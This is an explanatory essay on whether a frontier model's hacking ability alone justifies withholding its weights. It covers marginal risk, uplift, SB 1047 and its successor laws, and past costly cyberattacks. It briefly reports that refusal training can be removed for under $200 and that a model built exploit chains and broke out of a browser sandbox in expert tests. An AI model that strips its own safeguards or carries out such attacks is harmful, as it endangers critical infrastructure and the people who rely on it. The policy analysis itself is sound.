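# AI hacking capability as a sole reason to withhold frontier model weights

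## What does it mean to withhold a model's weights because it can hack?

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that use them. The developer of such a model can publish it as a file for anyone to download, or keep the file and let people use the model only through the developer's own service. Developers, governments and security researchers disagree about whether hacking skill alone is a good enough reason to withhold the file.

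A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and that each weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished weights make the model work, so anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model and modify it.

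An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The most capable hacking models have so far been closed. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, put the lag of the leading open models at four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

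Withholding weights is a narrower step than withholding a model, since a company can keep its weights private and still sell access to everyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: access only through a service that the developer controls, which keeps the weights private indefinitely; an early copy for selected defenders, which keeps them from the public until a set date; immediate open weights with built-in safeguards; and immediate open weights with few restrictions.

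### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. More people can get them, users can customise them more freely, and users can run them on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. Those three properties account for most of the appeal. The developer also cannot take the model back or see what people do with it.

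A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights can ask the hosting site to remove them, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep their copies and pass them on through file-sharing networks. Copies multiply quickly. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a 753-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Developers also cannot reliably control who gets the weights. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA 1 model in 2023, but the weights soon became available to practically anyone.

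Releasing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, ban accounts and tighten its filters when someone finds a way around them, but it can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's hardware. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but users can train it away. *Public Safety*, from a 2024 review of open weights by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with the model's performance intact.

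A model with open weights can still be hard to run. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running that model and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. People also talk closed models into doing forbidden things, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe. The fair comparison is between an open model and a closed model with its actual safeguards.

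### From a flaw to an installed fix

To see what hacking involves, suppose a small company sells PumpDesk, a program that lets engineers at a water utility start and stop pumps from a laptop at home. Years ago one of the company's programmers forgot a check on the login page, so a user who types a very long name can get in without a password. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break its security. A stranger notices the flaw. The company does not know about it and so has no fix, which makes it a zero-day.

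To reach the pumps, a stranger who knows about the flaw still has to write an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use the vulnerability. Here it is a short script that sends exactly the right long name. The script only gets the stranger an ordinary account on the login server. The stranger then needs another flaw to turn that account into an administrator's, and one more to open a path from the office network to the controllers that run the machinery, which engineers call operational technology. Code that joins all these steps is an exploit chain, and it fails if any step fails. The target also matters, because a water supply is critical infrastructure, a system whose loss would badly damage security, the economy, public health or safety. Power grids and hospitals are also critical infrastructure.

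Now a security researcher finds the same login flaw and reports it privately to the company. Two weeks later the company publishes a patch that restores the missing check. Any competent attacker can now find the flaw, which only two outsiders knew about before, by comparing the old code with the new. The utility installs updates four times a year, on nights when it can stop the pumps, and the next such night is ten weeks away. Those ten weeks are the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its being installed on the machines that need it. Once the engineers install the patch, the first step in the chain fails and the stranger's script stops working there.

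A capable AI model could speed up almost everyone in this story. It could help the stranger write the exploit chain and the researcher find the flaw. It could also draft the patch, and then help a latecomer work backwards from the patch to an exploit. It could do little to shorten the wait for scheduled maintenance.

### Marginal risk and uplift

A model can be capable of breaking into PumpDesk without the publication of its weights making the water supply less safe. The effect on safety depends on what Kapoor and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, tools and knowledge. If a free scanning tool already catches the login flaw, a model that catches it too has shown real skill but adds almost no risk. If only a few dozen specialists could build the full chain, and the model lets thousands of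 people build it, the added risk is large. The model's raw test score could be the same in both cases.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst first names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

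They also applied the steps to automated vulnerability discovery in February 2024 and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had access to "fuzzers", programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes, and to free attack toolkits such as Metasploit. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the discovery of flaws with open models. Models were far weaker then, and the judgement rested on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The same year, the NTIA called the marginal cyber risk of open weights unclear. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools and proprietary models people already have.

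How much risk a release adds depends on what counts as "already available". If the baseline includes every model now on the internet, a developer can always point to the last release and say that the next one adds little. A long run of such releases could add up to a great deal of risk, even if no single step looked serious. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) described a version of this problem in AI research, where scientists defended publication on the grounds that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They argued for ignoring that consideration and asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a sound rule for setting a norm, but it is less helpful to a single developer when a rival's model is already out, because holding back cannot undo the rival's release.

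Uplift is the same comparison made for one person. It is how much more that person can do with the model than without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a controlled trial in which only one group gets the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes uplift in an attack's chance of success, in the number of attacks, and in the size of the target. For the PumpDesk stranger, that could mean a chain that works more often, attempts on five hundred utilities instead of five, or an attack on a big city's waterworks instead of a village's. One developer's safety policy sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, measured against public research and tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the policy never defines how much uplift is material.

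Uplift also varies enormously between people. An expert team may need no help and a complete beginner may not be able to use it, so Shevlane and Dafoe expect published knowledge to benefit most those in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it alone. Commey's model makes a related point with a formula. Let $q$ be what a capability is worth to someone, and let $\lambda$ be the yearly rate at which that person would otherwise get hold of a substitute, by stealing a model, say, or waiting for a foreign one. The expected gain from an open release, looking $t$ years ahead, is

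$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is the full value multiplied by the chance that the person would still have had no substitute. Commey's baseline sets $\lambda$ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. (Both are assumptions, chosen for illustration.) One year out, release then adds about 39% of the full value for the sophisticated attackers and 50% for the defenders. For opportunists with no other route it adds nearly all of it. So withholding does least against the attackers with the most resources and most against casual ones, and it holds up defenders along the way. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each group would do, and the formula is silent on that.

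### Why hacking is a separate case

The question is whether the danger of hacking alone would justify withholding a model's weights, setting aside biological misuse, loss of human control over AI systems, and fraud. Answering it also requires deciding how much harm is too much. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

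People often argue about dangerous AI capabilities as a group, with biological weapons as the main example. Hacking differs from biological weapons, and most of the differences weaken the case for withholding a model's weights.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes one set of abilities that serves both to find and fix flaws and to design ways of exploiting them. The researcher who found the PumpDesk flaw had already done much of the work of fixing it, whereas someone who knows how to make a virus is not nearly as close to making a vaccine. This overlap also makes misuse of closed models harder to detect. A request to look for holes in a piece of code may come from its maintainer or from an attacker, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer watching the traffic will struggle to tell which. Monitoring,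 one of the main things a developer loses by releasing weights, is therefore somewhat less useful against hacking than it might seem.

Software is also unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates can carry it to users at little cost. They contrast this with viruses that have no vaccine, such as HIV. But they also count some physical systems as hard to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only full remedy was to replace the locks. A water utility that updates its software four times a year is harder to fix than a web browser but easier than a building that needs new locks.

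Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that computer security's habit of openness grew up around disclosing individual flaws and should not be carried over to AI without examination. A disclosed flaw gives the software's maker something specific to fix, but published weights can give everyone a means of finding flaws that nobody has listed yet.

Cyberattacks also happen all the time, so researchers can count them, estimate their cost and look for a change after a model comes out. This lets them test the claim that open weights will cause a wave of hacking. The *International AI Safety Report* places cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence, and finds that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. For biological weapons, it notes that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The evidence on hacking is less useful for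 predicting attacks on the scale SB 1047 addressed, because these are rare and a good record on small attacks is weak evidence about very large ones.

### Two decisions in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access for defensive work to partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This went well beyond keeping the weights private, since the public could not use the model even through Anthropic's service. Anthropic noted that its scaling policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision. It has also restricted later versions to vetted organisations, according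 to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

Z.ai took the opposite approach four months later. When it presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, it withheld the weights for what it said would be two weeks of safety testing, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the ongoing registration requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic have for their strongest hacking models. On August 28 the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had already acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after the release.

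## How much cyber harm did SB 1047 and later rules require?

When Anthropic and Z.ai made their choices in 2026, California had no law that barred a developer from releasing a model because it was too dangerous. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have done so. It passed both houses in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill put a figure on the damage that developers would have had to guard against, so it is a more useful standard than a general warning about dangerous hacking.

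### The cyberattack clause

Section 22602(g)(1) lists four kinds of "critical harm". Item (B), on hacking, covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model must either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions for conducting" it.

The bill's dollar figure would have risen each year with California's consumer prices, starting in 2026. The bill defines neither "mass casualties" nor "damage", so the courts would have had to decide which losses counted toward that figure. If attackers shut down a water utility for a week, the ruined pumps might cost a few million dollars to replace, while the factories and restaurants that had to close might lose many times that.

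The damage from small attacks could be counted together, because the clause covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". If one gang used a model to break into PumpDesk at 200 water utilities, and each utility spent $3 million recovering, the total would be $600 million, even though no single break-in came near the threshold. It is much less clear that attacks by 200 unrelated gangs, one on each utility, would count as a series. That uncertainty is a problem for open weights, because many unrelated people can use a published model.

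The bill defines critical infrastructure as any asset, system or network, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A payment network could qualify, but a chain of clothes shops would not, even if a hack cost it $500 million. Another state's power grid would qualify only if losing it would badly hurt California.

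Item (C) has no such limit on targets. It covers the same casualties or damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A model that emptied bank accounts on its own could qualify. Item (D) takes in other grave harms of comparable severity, which would have given a determined prosecutor some room. (Item (A) concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

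The phrase "precise instructions" is harder to apply. A finished script that breaks into PumpDesk would almost certainly count, even if a human runs it, while a general explanation of how password checks fail would not. A model that only points to the faulty line of code falls between the two, but it probably doesn't qualify, because the attacker still has to work out how to use the flaw and write the exploit.

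### What the bill left out

Section 22602(g)(2) excludes some harms from the definition, including harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources. If a security blog has already explained the PumpDesk flaw, a developer whose model repeats the explanation would not be responsible for the resulting harm. But the exclusion applies only to information, so it would not cover an attack that the model itself carried out at 200 utilities, even if the blog described every step.

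The bill also does not count other "covered models", those big enough for it to regulate, as public sources. A developer therefore could not defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally large model. This addresses part of the "somebody else soon will" problem that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

Another exclusion covers harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Hackers usually run a model inside a program that lets it use scanners and other tools. If a scanner and an off-the-shelf attack kit would have caused the same harm without the model, the developer would not be responsible. The bill also excludes harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. Because that list includes storage, a developer that secured its weights poorly could have been responsible for harm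 a thief caused with them.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 addressed the comparison with existing tools more directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March 20, 2024 version, which centred on "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause a listed harm that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. Capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model also counted. A developer could avoid most of the draft's duties by showing that it could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability, with a margin for safety.

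The draft's wording is close to marginal risk, and the final bill's is less so. An expert team, perhaps one working for a government, might use a model to save a few weeks on a power grid attack it could have carried out without help. The draft would not have counted this attack, because the attack would not have been significantly more difficult without the model. Under the final text, the model may still have "materially enabled" it. The exclusion for public information would not help the developer, because an ordinary person cannot look up the team's private expertise.

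### How likely the harm had to be

SB 1047 assessed a model's capability separately from the risk that it would cause harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Section 22603(c) then barred the developer from releasing the model publicly if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. A very capable model could therefore have been legal to release if its safeguards made the harm unlikely enough.

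The bill gives no probability for "unreasonable". Courts would probably have turned to the law of negligence, where American judges have a well-known rule of thumb from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, and withholding a widely useful model could easily cost more than that. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the developer has a much harder case to make. The bill leaves open whether $B$ should include the benefits that the public loses when a developer withholds a model, which for open weights may be most of the burden.

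The same bar applied to open and closed models, but it would have been harder to meet with open weights. The developer of a closed model could reduce the risk by monitoring traffic and banning accounts. The developer of an open model would have stayed responsible for copies that other people modified, unless those people used at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, costing over $10 million, to do so. Training away a model's refusals can cost a couple of hundred dollars, far below that threshold. However, the bill's shutdown rule did not amount to a ban on open weights, because it covered only the copies a developer controlled.

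### Five tests

Put together, the final text and the March draft give five tests for whether hacking ability should stop a release:

- Size of damage: mass casualties or at least $500 million, counting a connected series of attacks together.
- Type of target: critical infrastructure, in the bill's broad sense.
- The model's role: it carries out the attack, or gives instructions precise enough for someone else to carry it out.
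- What was possible without it: the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause with the information, tools and models that people already had.
- Likelihood: the risk is unreasonable, given what it would cost to avoid.

The case for withholding has to satisfy all five tests. A model that writes a perfect exploit for a web shop satisfies the test of the model's role and perhaps no other. The test of what was possible without the model, unlike the bill's, counts every existing model, including large ones, which is the right comparison for measuring what a release adds. The bill's narrower comparison makes more sense as a rule for a whole industry, since it stops developers from using each other's models as an excuse.

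### Would the bill have covered GLM-5.3?

Under SB 1047, these tests applied only to covered models. Until 2027, that meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

There is a standard rule of thumb for estimating training operations:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. GLM-5.3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the weights are active for any one token. *LARK* (2026), a paper on using language models to write verified code for graphics chips, gives its active parameters as 40 billion. To reach the bill's threshold,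 Z.ai would have had to train it on

$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 40 \times 10^{9}} \approx 4.17 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or about 417 trillion.

The real number is much lower. Z.ai's page for the model gives no token count, but there is a close substitute. According to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got its improvements by scaling up post-training, the later stage that builds skills on top of the base. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* places both in the same line of architecture as GLM-5, which also has 40 billion active parameters. Z.ai's own technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), puts the training data for that model's base at 28.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives

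$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (28.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about 7% of the threshold.

The estimate could be off by a fair amount without changing the answer. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2's base on more data than GLM-5's, and it has not published how much computing went into post-training. But this extra computing would have to be nearly 14 times that of the base training for the total to reach 10²⁶. The calculation should use GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters, because the inactive weights add almost no computation for a given token. Using all 744 billion parameters by mistake gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

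GLM-5.3 also falls below the bill's $100 million cost minimum. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, both rough assumptions, the base training cost about $12 million. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold by regulation, but the cost minimum was set in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the bill to a model this cheap. The heavy post-training would not have made the model covered either, because the bill's separate rule for modified models applied only when the starting model was already covered.

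So SB 1047 would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, however well the model could hack. The release might even have weakened the bill's restrictions on bigger models. Because GLM-5.3 is not a covered model, anything an ordinary person could learn from it would count as publicly accessible, and a developer above the threshold could have used that as an excuse.

The March draft would probably have covered GLM-5.3, because it applied to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GLM-5.3's download page lists a score of 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI almost certainly used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model of that class. Newsom's veto message complained that the final bill's focus on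 the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, and he was right about open models and hacking.

### The laws that followed

California adopted a law on frontier models exactly a year after the veto, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027.

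| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as signed | SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Mass casualties | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Hacking that counts | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention | Attacks a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
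| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, plus some models distilled from them | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later training |
| Main effect | No release at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk | Developers must publish safety plans |

The dollar figure doubled, but the row on hacking is the bigger change. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert-level help to a human is enough for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but not for hacking. If a criminal gang steers an open model step by step through an attack on a power company, the attack falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The law does not settle whether the definition covers an attack that a gang member starts with one instruction and then leaves to the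 model.

SB 53 also counts the harm from a single incident, so the losses from the 200 break-ins at water utilities would probably not be added together. But the law does not require the target to be critical infrastructure. The damage must be to property, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that a fall in a company's share value does not count.

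SB 53 is tighter than SB 1047 in two places. Its exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning any broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not invoke it by pointing to GLM-5.3. The law also counts the computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10²⁶ threshold, and it has no cost test. GLM-5.3 would still need an enormous amount of post-training to reach that threshold. The legislature seems to have expected such cases, since its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and call for more legislation.

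SB 53 does not bar any release. Developers above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model, and the larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These duties also apply to open models, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. The Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch", and amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

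New York's law went through a similar change in a few months. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version the legislature passed, much like SB 1047, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes two routes to that harm, mass-casualty weapons and a model committing crimes on its own, so this bill, too, left out hacking directed by humans.

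The version on the New York State Senate's website also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That rule could have reached some cheap models that SB 1047 missed. GLM-5 used distillation between stages of its own training, but that would not have counted because the teacher model was far below the frontier threshold. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California on which models the law covers. The amended text, also on the Senate's website, has the same condition as SB 53 on human oversight of cyberattacks.

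The European Union did not set a damage figure. Companies can sign its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess the risk of cyber offence, among others. This risk includes large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and a model can add to it by making attacks significantly easier or significantly increasing what attackers can achieve. The code covers help to human attackers, which SB 53 leaves out. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and should release a model only if the risk stays within that limit.

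The AI Act's compute threshold is also ten times lower. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. Training GLM-5's base model took an estimated 68% of that. If post-training used half as much compute as the base training, GLM-5.3 would be over the threshold, so Z.ai may already have crossed it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking, based on what a model can do. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to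 finish, given only a broad goal.

Neither condition requires an estimate of damage, so a model can cross the Critical line without anyone showing that severe harm is likely. OpenAI's framework does define "severe harm", as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it uses that definition to explain why OpenAI tracks hacking at all. The dollar figure is several hundred times SB 1047's. The framework also compares what a model makes possible with what existing tools and resources allow without frontier AI, such as those of 2021. This baseline leaves out nearly every language model now in use, so the comparison doesn't measure how much risk a new release adds today.

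In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had become the first to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it put together a new test using 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on those, Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another expert-led test, it went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

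This is strong evidence on one of the five tests, the model's role, because Astra found the flaws and built the exploit chains itself. It is weaker evidence on the others, because a browser is very different from the controllers in a power station, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how likely an attack was or how much it would cost. A developer could therefore accept all of OpenAI's results without knowing whether the model met SB 1047's standard.

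OpenAI also released Astra to the public even though it had reached Critical. The company delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released it on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills, with wider access for defenders to follow. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky and used monitoring that could stop suspicious work. It admitted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

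Most of those protections depend on OpenAI running the model on its own machines, so a developer who published the weights of an equally capable model could not rely on them.

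## How often have cyberattacks on critical infrastructure done that much damage?

At least two cyberattacks on critical infrastructure have each done more than $500 million of damage: NotPetya in 2017 and the attack on Change Healthcare in 2024. WannaCry, also in 2017, may be a third. There is no public evidence that any of them depended on AI. These were extreme cases. The US cybersecurity agency CISA put the median cost of an incident to an American organisation at between $56,000 and $1.7 million, according to *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. SB 1047's $500 million threshold is about 300 times the higher figure.

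### Six large attacks

On June 27, 2017, a program called NotPetya began scrambling files on computers in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no way to unlock the files. Fortune (2018) reported that the US and UK governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how NotPetya spread. The attackers planted a back door in M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. NotPetya then used two tools to move between computers. EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had written and hackers had leaked in April, broke into Windows machines that lacked a recent patch. Mimikatz pulled administrators' passwords from those machines' memory, and NotPetya used the passwords to enter machines that did have the patch, so one unpatched computer could bring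 down an otherwise well-maintained network.

NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and its terminals in New York and New Jersey went back to working on paper. The drug maker Merck could not fill some vaccine orders. In Pennsylvania, a health system with two hospitals lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

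WannaCry had used EternalBlue six weeks earlier. It infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and hit FedEx and the UK's National Health Service. Columbia University's school of international affairs puts the losses at about $4 billion (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack.

In May 2021, attackers used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Houston to the southeastern United States. Drivers there faced brief gasoline shortages. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate that the company had paid $4.4 million and that the attackers had got in with the password to an old remote-access account. Logging in did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

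The head of UnitedHealth, Change Healthcare's parent company, told Congress that the attackers who locked Change's systems in February 2024 also got in with a stolen login that wasn't protected by multifactor authentication. Change processes billions of insurance claims a year, and the attack disrupted payments around the country, according to ABC News' *UnitedHealth has a strong second quarter, but cyberattack keeps it cautious*. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at $3.09 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*.

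The most recent of the six attacks stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks from September 1, 2025. In October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Wells (2025) gives the Centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with a higher figure possible if the attack had damaged factory control systems. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. How the attackers got in is less clear, though teiss mentions reports that they targeted employees.

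The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 and December 2016 are the only ones of the six in which intruders operated physical machinery themselves. In 2015 they emailed infected attachments to power company staff, stole passwords and opened circuit breakers remotely. Nearly 230,000 people lost power, according to CyberScoop, but engineers restored it within about six hours. US prosecutors accuse the Russian military unit behind NotPetya of these attacks too.

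The table below treats every victim as if it were in California, because SB 1047 protected only systems whose loss would badly hurt that state.

| Attack | Damage estimate | How the attackers got in | At least $500 million? | Critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | No standard dollar figure | Infected emails, then stolen passwords (2015) | Probably not | Yes |
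| WannaCry, May 2017 | About $4 billion (Columbia SIPA) | Leaked exploit for a flaw that had a patch | Yes | Partly: hospitals, but also ordinary firms |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $1.8 billion for eight firms, plus $7.3 billion for their customers (Crosignani and colleagues) | Hacked tax software, then the same exploit and stolen passwords | Yes | Yes, in large part: ports, hospitals, banks |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | $4.4 million ransom; no official total | Password, no second check | Unclear | Yes |
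| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | $3.09 billion (UnitedHealth) | Stolen login, no second check | Yes | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | $2.5 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |

The Jaguar Land Rover attack is the hardest to classify. It was the most expensive cyberattack in British history, but its £1.9 billion cost is less than 0.1% of what the UK produces in a year, which is hard to call debilitating. WannaCry is also doubtful. The UK's health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, so the attack passes both tests only if several hundred million dollars of the remaining losses fell on other critical systems.

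### What counts as damage

SB 1047 did not define "damage", and estimates for NotPetya differ by a factor of ten. American prosecutors put three victims' losses at nearly $1 billion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the security company Cybereason added up the losses that companies had reported by late 2017 and got $1.2 billion. The eight companies that Crosignani and colleagues list lost a total of about $1.8 billion, which excludes every victim in Ukraine. NetSec.news repeats the popular figure of more than $10 billion.

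All of these are above the threshold, and so is a much stricter count that includes only two transport companies. Maersk lost about $300 million and FedEx $400 million, for a total of about $700 million.

The choice of which losses to count matters more for smaller attacks. A victim's own losses include the ransom, the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems, and the business it loses in the meantime. The ransom is often the smallest part. UnitedHealth paid $22 million, less than 1% of its total cost. Lost business can be the largest. NotPetya cost the food company Mondelez $180 million. Mondelez spent $84 million of that on investigating and restoring its networks, and most of the rest was lost sales, so a court that counted only repairs would have counted less than half of the damage. The choice makes no difference for the Change Healthcare attack, because UnitedHealth's $2.2 billion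 of response costs and its $867 million of business disruption would each pass the threshold alone.

A cyberattack can cost its direct victims' customers more than it costs the victims themselves. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims with those of similar companies that did not. They put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times what the direct victims reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. At that ratio, an attack that cost its direct victims $100 million would reach $500 million once a court added their customers' losses. But the ratio comes from one attack on some very large suppliers. It also measures harm to particular companies, and some of the business they lost probably went to competitors.

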